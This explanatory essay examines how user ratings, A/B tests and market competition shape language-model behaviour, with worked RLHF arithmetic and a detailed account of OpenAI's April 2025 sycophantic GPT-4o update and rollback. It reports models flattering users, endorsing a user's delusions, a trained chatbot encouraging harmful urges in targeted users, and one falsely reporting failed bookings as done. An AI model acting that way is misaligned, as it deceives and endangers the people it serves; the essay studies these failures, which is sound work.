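# User and Market Preference as a Selection Pressure on Language Models

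## What does it mean for users and markets to select how a model behaves?

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a handful of new versions of ChatGPT's default model on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI released that version.

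Language models are the programs that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, and people's preferences strongly influence how they behave. Developers collect paid raters' judgments, thumbs-up clicks, votes on public leaderboards, and data on return visits and subscriptions, all of which have some influence on which model the public gets and how it talks. In biology, a selection pressure is a condition that makes some variants survive and multiply more than others, and several writers on AI now apply the term to user preference. Whether the term fits depends on what varies, who chooses, and whether any traits of the chosen variant carry over into later models.

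### How a chatbot is made

A developer first trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it has no settled way of answering a person. It gets one in post-training, which turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began post-training by fine-tuning the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make high-rated responses more likely and low-rated ones less likely.

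The ratings come from several sources. OpenAI's signals, for example, included correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. A program can check whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is right, and Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) note in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that reinforcement learning has helped most with tasks that allow such a check. But developers have no such check for whether an answer is tactful or pleasant to read, so they ask people to compare answers. Since people cannot compare every answer a model writes in training, developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to rate answers in people's place.

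Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the practice to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control. Its usual mathematical core is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns choices between pairs into scores. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the chance that a judge prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp is the exponential function. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 10.11, is 0.73. Judges should pick A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73, because, as Lambert points out, only the difference between scores matters. To train the reward model, developers give it pairs of answers between which a human has already chosen, and they penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it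 assigned to the human's choice. In the example the penalty is 0.31 if the human picked A and 1.31 if the human picked B. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores shift until they fit the choices as well as they can.

The formula also works in the other direction, which shows how a mild preference can have a strong effect. If raters choose A over B 60 times in 100, the two scores differ by only about 0.41. Yet a model that did nothing except maximize its score would give answer A every time, even though four raters in ten preferred B. The score also doesn't show why the other six preferred A. They may have found it more accurate, or only more flattering. OpenAI combined several signals, set their relative weights, and called the choice of signals a difficult question.

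Training often gives a developer several candidate versions of a model. OpenAI tested its candidates with questions on mathematics, coding and chat, ran safety evaluations, and had experienced staff use the models to form an impression of them. It then ran A/B tests on promising candidates, giving the new version to a small number of randomly chosen users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These reactions included thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Someone at the company then had to decide whether to release the candidate.

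### The conditions for evolution by selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection let us ask fairly precisely whether any of this amounts to evolution. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The members of a population must differ (variation), some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation), and offspring must resemble their parents in whatever made the parents successful (heredity). While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

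Lewontin's conditions for selection allow any mechanism of inheritance, including culture as well as genes. They don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. The conditions therefore don't rule out selection in a population of computer programs or in a market that is still growing.

Heredity is the easiest condition to forget when the subject is a commercial product. Suppose a company picks the friendliest of five candidate models, then a year later builds its next model from fresh data by a different method. The choice mattered a good deal to that year's users, but if it left no trace in the next model, nothing has evolved in Lewontin's sense, however strong the users' preference was.

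Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, built a toy market in which all three conditions hold by design. Twenty copies of one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems for play money. The copies differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. New copies replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded versions of the most profitable survivors' prompts. One version of the market fined wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. The other version paid for any answer, right or wrong, and charged for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote. Token use fell by about half, but accuracy also fell, to 10%. The successful prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator", and a model gets long multiplications wrong when it shows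 no working.

The payment rule in that second market neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy, and no agent knew the rule. When the experimenters removed agents at random instead, accuracy if anything rose slightly, so selection caused the fall, not a bias in the rewording. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of selection can degrade a trait nobody was targeting, but it doesn't show that the chatbot market meets the three conditions, because the experimenters supplied the copying themselves.

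### Four points at which preference acts

User preference can influence a chatbot at four points in its development and sale. The earliest is the *training reward*. The developer trains a reward model on raters' comparisons of answers or on clicks from live conversations, and training then moves the chatbot toward the kind of answer that scores well.

The next stage is the *release choice*, in which the developer compares how much test users like several finished candidates, releases one and shelves the others. The developer chose HH at this stage.

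*Market choice* is people choosing between products once they are on sale. It shifts revenue and market share, and it affects models indirectly, through how developers respond. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. A goal like that gives staff a reason to adjust the training reward and the release choice.

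The last point is *imitation*, when other developers copy what succeeded. They can adopt a rival's published methods, train on text its model produces, or build on the model itself if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) are public. Any of these may pass on a trait that nobody asked to copy.

### Changing one model and sorting many

The training reward differs from the rest because it modifies a single model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights step by step, to the biological development of one organism. It compares the choices of developers, consumers and regulators, which affect which models people use, ban or copy, to the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in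 Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) makes the same distinction. It calls training "developmental optimisation" and applies evolution to whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, retain, distill into successors or abandon.

A training step overwrites the weights of a single model. At release, a developer chooses one of several complete models and shelves the rest. Market choice and imitation also operate on finished models that differ from one another. These three processes sort distinct variants, which is what Lewontin's conditions describe.

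The distinction between training and selection is not perfectly sharp. Hammond and colleagues call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure in the construction of today's most powerful systems, and they say only that replacement by developers and users could become more relevant in future. Training can also reasonably be treated as selection among the model's possible answers, as Soubki and colleagues do. Each update makes some answers more probable and others less, so any trait that is common among the rewarded answers spreads, even if the reward does not depend on it.

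Researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model went on to follow almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Each problem had four options, so following suggestions that were right half the time earned more reward than guessing. The result matters for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, because deference grew here without any rater approving of it. But this selection happened inside one model, in a training run that one developer could stop, whereas rival products in a market have no common owner.

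Later selection can also act on traits that a model acquired in training. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which is selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. Language models can inherit acquired characteristics, although such inheritance is a discredited account of how animals evolve. A developer can start a new version from the old one's weights, and the new version then keeps the effects of the old one's post-training unless further training removes them.

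When a chatbot gains subscribers, its owner runs more copies of the same model, which doesn't in itself produce new models. For market choice to count as propagation, popularity has to lead to successors. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) claims that high-scoring models attract more usage and therefore gain more successors. This is plausible, since revenue pays for the next training run and other developers tend to imitate successful models. But the paper uses the claim to connect an abstract simulation to commercial practice, and confirming it would require records of which models developers built on.

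### Two readings

On the population-level reading, the developers' intentions hardly matter. Many companies release many models, users stay with some and leave others, and the companies that gain users have more money for their next model and more imitators. Whatever keeps users will become more common, whether the companies wanted it, failed to notice it or disliked it. Traits linked to it will also spread, as wrong answers did in the simulated market. A company that removes a trait that keeps users loses customers to one that has kept it, so careful companies end up with less influence on later models. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made an argument of this type in 2023.

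On the product-optimization reading, the evolutionary vocabulary adds little. A company chose a measure, such as how many users return each day, trained and tested its models against it, and got more of it, along with side effects it had not looked for. Makers of consumer products do this all the time. Somebody is responsible for every step and can reverse it, as when OpenAI began withdrawing HH within days. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, one of Hendrycks's critics, accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that AI systems evolve through some form of selection, but denies that this alone makes them selfish or dangerous. He thinks the outcome depends on what the systems are selected for and who decides which ones get copied. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a related distinction between breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control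 copying, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

Who could stop an unwanted trait depends on whether it comes from a developer's own measure or is kept in place by competition. If the developer's measure produced it, that developer can remove it from its own product by changing the measure, adding a test or going back to an earlier version, whatever other companies do. If competition keeps the trait in place, a developer can still fix its own model, but the trait will persist in other companies' models, and its users may move to those. Stopping the trait would then require collective restraint, through an agreement or a law. Müller and colleagues go much further and want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under centralized human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN. That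 is an understandable response to open-ended evolution, but it would be far out of proportion to one company's badly chosen usage target.

Both readings may also be true of the same trait at different times. A company could introduce flattery through a mistake in the training reward that its engineers could undo in a week, then find that users who have grown fond of the flattery leave when the company removes it. Knowing how a trait got into a model is therefore not enough to tell whether users and markets are selecting for it. One also has to look at whether users leave when a developer removes the trait, and whether the rivals they go to have kept it.

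## Why do approval ratings favor agreeable answers?

Researchers most often trace sycophancy to human ratings. They argue that raters like agreement slightly more than they should, and that training turns this mild preference into a firm habit. The amplification is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but the evidence on whether raters have the preference has grown more mixed since 2023.

### How training magnifies a preference

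A chatbot that learns only to maximize its score can drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then looks for the probabilities p(y), one for each possible answer y, that maximize

average reward − β · KL(p, p0)

where p0(y) is the probability that the starting model gave to the answer. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. It is the average of ln(p(y)/p0(y)) over the answers the trained model writes. The number β sets the price of moving.

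At the best compromise, the quantity r(y) − β · ln(p(y)/p0(y)), an answer's reward minus its part of the penalty, must be equal for all answers. If it were higher for one answer than for the others, shifting a little probability to that answer would gain more reward than it cost. Solving for p(y) gives a standard result:

p(y) is proportional to p0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on this formula, but its β is the reciprocal of the one here.

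Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, the model can either agree or correct it, and raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.05), which is about 55. A model that started at even odds would then agree about 98% of the time.

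Dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by 20, so the factor of 55 is the raters' odds, 1.22 to 1, raised to the twentieth power. With β at 1, the model would agree 55% of the time, as often as the raters chose agreement, and with β at 0.2 it would agree 73% of the time. The penalty therefore determines how far the model's rate of agreement exceeds the raters' rate.

The example's two answers differ only in agreeableness, but real raters also reward accuracy, so an unwelcome correction can still get the higher rating. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With the same reward gap, a model that began by agreeing once in 1,000 answers would end up agreeing only about 5% of the time. Finally, the formula assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the optimum, and neither is true in practice.

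Shapira and colleagues point out that how strongly raters prefer an answer can also matter more than how often they choose it. For example, an agreeable answer might beat nine of ten possible corrections 55% of the time but lose to the tenth, an unusually clear one, 90% of the time. It would win slightly more than half of all comparisons, but its score would be a little below the corrections' average because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins.

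Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement when, among the answers the starting model would have given, agreement has a positive covariance with exp(r/β). This covariance has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, a basic identity of evolutionary theory, except that the population is one model's possible answers.

They then checked how often real reward models favor agreement with a mistake. They took factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's answer, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers generated.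 On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, the same procedure made sycophancy less common.

A rater may favor an answer that endorses a mistake because it seems kinder, even if the rater knows better. Or the rater may share the mistake and believe the answer is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes do the most damage when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens whenever a user clicks thumbs up.

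### Paid raters and simulated users

Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of the raters themselves. It began by showing that sycophancy was common in five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

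"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also examined what raters had rewarded. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and fit with the user's views. The pairs came from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being picked when the others were equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though not always at the top, so the 55% in the worked example is about the right size. Truthful answers were also more likely to be picked.

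In a smaller experiment on 266 misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher in 45% of cases. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, also tended to choose the explained corrections, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. None of them had voiced the misconception themselves, so their errors look more like a failure to tell which of two convincing answers was true than a taste for flattery.

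Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback to suit the user and repeated the user's errors. But when Sharma and colleagues instead drew up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers repeated errors less often. They also found that the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

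Developers have to pay crowdworkers for ratings, but they get clicks from users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained directly on those clicks. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the simulated users gave replies a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers retrained the model on these ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging these urges.

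Not every real user would reward such advice, so the researchers reduced the share who did to 2%. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while everyone else got sound advice. The amplification formula predicts this result because it applies to each prompt separately. When a prompt contains clues about who is asking, the model earns the highest reward by tailoring its answer to that person.

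The researchers' remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to curb the therapy chatbot's harmful behavior. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations before training. In a travel setting, where the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, this stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often detected no change, including for the therapy chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

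All the users were simulated, and their profiles hinted at which of them were gullible, although the result held when the researchers removed that hint. The experiment is good evidence of what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but a simulation can't show how many real users do so.

### What people approve of, and what they regret

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how people respond when they do. The study covered 11 models. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with public weights, and dates the tests to March through August 2025. The study used a version of GPT-4o from before the flattering update of April 2025.

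On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included lying about having sent documents and faking a supervisor's signature.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants followed. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or faulted them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, those who received sycophantic replies also said they were 13% more likely to bring similar questions to the chatbot again. They felt 25% more in the right and were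 10% less willing to make amends than people whose chatbot had disapproved. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that sycophantic answers affect even users who recognize them.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and no group got a neutral reply. People evidently prefer hearing that they were right to hearing that they were wrong, but they might like a fair-minded answer, which grants them a point or two before disagreeing, more than plain flattery. The 13% figure also reflects only what participants said they intended to do, and nobody tracked whether they came back.

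*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same lead author as the 2023 paper, used Anthropic's data on 1.5 million real conversations with Claude to look for exchanges that could disempower the user. A conversation counted if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

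For ratings, they used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower, of all three kinds, got a thumbs up more often than average. Where there were signs that the harm had actually happened, approval depended on the kind of harm. Users who had visibly adopted a false belief still approved at above-average rates, presumably because they didn't know it was false. But approval was well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's decisions or adopted its moral judgments. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and came back to say "it wasn't me".

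That reversal suggests that an early thumbs up can be a poor guide to what a user will think later. It doesn't show how often people change their minds, because the researchers could detect this kind of harm mainly when the user expressed regret. A user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. People who rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's own reward models, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select the best answer. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random. A developer can therefore keep most of the bias in raw clicks out of its training signal, though this reward model did not make disempowering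 answers less common.

### When agreement is warranted

A user who is right should be told so, but much of the evidence so far treats agreement as a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They took three large collections of human choices between answers and had a language model judge whether the user's claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The collections were the Anthropic dataset that Sharma and colleagues analyzed in 2023, data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment, which contains choices by people in five countries.

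In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, raters picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest when the user had been right, so flattery looks like a much less likely explanation.

The datasets diverged on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, the winning answer was more agreeable than the loser 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. That margin was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Community Alignment margin fell to −7.7 where users made unsupported claims about themselves, so those raters tended to mark down unearned validation. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture that people judge agreement less harshly when they asked the question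 themselves, but supports it only weakly, because the crowdworkers behind the Anthropic data also played the part of the user.

Shapira and colleagues cite four papers for the view that systems seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge mistaken premises, but participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. These findings may both be right, because users can find out that a factual answer was wrong but have no definitive way to check advice about a quarrel with a friend.

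Training on approval ratings could produce sycophancy even when the ratings are well-founded. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will mostly have good reasons to reward agreement, but the reward model may still learn to reward agreement itself. The chatbot would then also agree with users who are wrong. Sycophancy would in that case be a correlated trait, spreading because it is linked to something raters have reason to reward.

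### How much recent models differ

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also compared 14 models on 3,298 messages written to invite undue agreement. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The rate at which they gave in ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with Claude models among those near zero. A general human liking for agreement can't by itself explain such a wide range. Much of the difference must come from how each developer trains its models.

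The models gave in to users at an average rate of 34.2% when a message signaled that disagreement was unwelcome, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. Raters also had a stronger preference for validating answers in conversations where users signaled that disagreement was unwelcome.

Many chatbots now store facts about a person and place them before each new question. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, undue agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Both the users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to such information, not how often the problem occurs in daily use.

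### Causes other than ratings

If ratings were the main cause of sycophancy, it should appear, or at least rise sharply, when a developer trains on them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. The stages included pretraining on ordinary text, instruction tuning on example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. On a test of social sycophancy, which covers things like validating users and accepting their framing of a problem, nearly all of the increase had happened by the end of instruction tuning:

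| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Two further tests measured whether the models echoed a user's opinions and whether they dropped correct answers under pressure. Across the nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check and did not use human preferences. Similarly, in the arithmetic experiment, a model learned to follow users' suggestions although the reward depended only on correctness.

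The training examples themselves are one likely reason. Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. Examples from instruction tuning and preference training activated it about equally on average, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many instruction-tuning examples. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from instruction tuning.

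Developers can also write the bias into their own grading rules. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to draft rules for an AI judge to reward values such as empathy or supportiveness. The rules for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model under rules that promoted either one of 20 such values or its opposite. Undue agreement averaged 39.9% when the rules promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted the opposite. The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. When they drew values at random, some increased undue agreement and others reduced it.

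These results are consistent with the amplification formula. A model that already echoes users' opinions 92% of the time, as SmolLM3 did after instruction tuning, has little room to get worse. And if reward models favor correction on most prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found, increases in agreement on some prompts and decreases on others could largely cancel out. The formula describes what happens where raters favor agreement, and that preference seems to have added little to the agreement these three models already showed.

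Yang and colleagues conclude that users' preferences may be less responsible than developers' choice of training data. But they acknowledge that larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the example answers for instruction tuning. This weakens their case somewhat, because the small models may have learned some of the raters' preferences by imitating those answers.

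## What happened when OpenAI chose ChatGPT versions by user reaction?

Developers of large commercial chatbots rarely publish how they train on users' reactions, so most of the evidence comes from small open models and laboratory experiments. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a partial exception. After the update went wrong, OpenAI published two postmortems (accounts of a failure and its causes) within a week. Later that year, employees told the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal much that the company had left out. The details below on training methods and tests come mainly from OpenAI. The version names HH and GG, the dispute among staff and the finding about users returning daily come from the press.

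### From many versions to one

In the year after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. It often built an update by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in a single model. OpenAI intended the April 2025 changes to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data.

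Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the Times. Employees told them that engineers had created many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. The company kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and compared only those in A/B tests with users. Of these, users liked HH's answers best and came back to it most often.

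The first round of tests probably affected what the second could detect. If the surviving versions were all strong at science and coding, users' reactions would depend more on manner, such as tone, length and readiness to praise. This is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the candidates' scores. The company had already released a GPT-4o update for its popularity in August 2024. OpenAI wrote in the release notes that users "tend to prefer" the update, but admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the answers differed.

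HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said it had concluded that HH felt off. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. The company wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some expert testers found the model's behavior slightly off, it said, but they worried more about tone and style. The difference matters because releasing the model was a more deliberate risk if the company had already identified the problem as sycophancy than if its testers were only uneasy. Both accounts may be true if OpenAI didn't count a discussion on Slack as a formal test result. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy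 in GPT-4o for some time.

The testers were uneasy about the update, but it had scored well on many measures. Nathan Lambert estimated in his newsletter Interconnects that something like hundreds of signals are available before such a release, and noted that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky to AI researchers. OpenAI described its decision in similar terms, as a choice between releasing the update and holding it back because a few people disliked how it felt, even though it had done well in every measured respect. OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

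### Complaints and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. One had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Other examples were more worrying. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* that the chatbot encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who told ChatGPT about giving up medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

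By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which took effect quickly because it didn't alter the model's weights. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, had said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so the prompt may have been part of the problem, though it was unlikely to be all of it. According to Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder (2025), prompting alone can't remove sycophancy that training has put into the weights. On Monday the company started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

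That previous version was GG, from late March, which was also sycophantic. On Sunday, Altman had complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covers both versions. He had also agreed with a user who found the model "very yes-man like lately". The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) dates that exchange to April 25, the day OpenAI finished releasing HH, so the user is very unlikely to have meant only HH. eWeek also traced the problem to the March 27 update.

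OpenAI could have gone back to a version before GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, although Altman had just publicly criticized its manner. GG's sycophancy was a correlated trait, which survived the rollback because it was in the same weights as abilities the company valued.

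### Why users complained about a version that users had preferred

Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist quoted by Nolan, suggested that HH was like New Coke, the 1985 recipe that did well in Coca-Cola's taste tests and then provoked a customer backlash. In her view, a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but people hate constant flattery. This explanation fits the thumbs-up clicks and paired choices, since in both cases users judge a single answer. It fits the daily return rate less well, because users in an A/B test normally keep the same version throughout the trial, and those who had HH came back more often. The trial may have been too short for them to tire of it, but OpenAI has not disclosed how long it lasted.

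The people who complained may also have differed from the average user. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even 50,000 angry posts, each from a different person, would have come from only 0.01% of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say that the company's "most vocal users" hated HH, but other users may have felt differently. An A/B test can measure the average reaction correctly and still miss a small group who find the product repellent or for whom it is dangerous.

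Nothing in the public record indicates that OpenAI lost customers over HH, though two days would hardly have been long enough to notice. The company said it monitored early usage along with other signals, but it gave no figures. OpenAI and its employees described criticism from users, followed by a judgment among staff that the model's behavior was unacceptable. This kind of pressure can work much faster than a loss of market share, but it depends on people noticing the fault. HH's flattery was crude enough that people noticed it easily.

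### The causes OpenAI gave

OpenAI said in its first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, published on May 2, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

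A small example shows how this can happen even if neither signal is new to flattery or changes its opinion of it. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the clicks favor the flattering answer by 0.4. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the clicks 0.2, the flattering answer's net advantage is

0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08

and training favors candor. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the advantage becomes

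0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = +0.04

and training favors flattery. With the penalty β at 0.05, as in the earlier example of amplification, a model that started at even odds would flatter about 17% of the time under the first set of weights and 69% under the second. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights, but they show that a moderate change in the mix can reverse the direction of training.

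The same arithmetic explains how several changes could each look harmless alone. If three changes each raised the net advantage by 0.03, any one of them would leave it negative, at −0.05, but all three together would bring it to +0.01. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the balance toward sycophancy. OpenAI was less sure about memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no demonstrated effect overall.

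Employees gave the Times a blunter explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams held an impromptu meeting on the Monday the rollback began, reviewed what had gone into HH, and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said publicly that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. All of these explanations come from OpenAI or its employees. Nobody outside the company has retrained GPT-4o without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappears.

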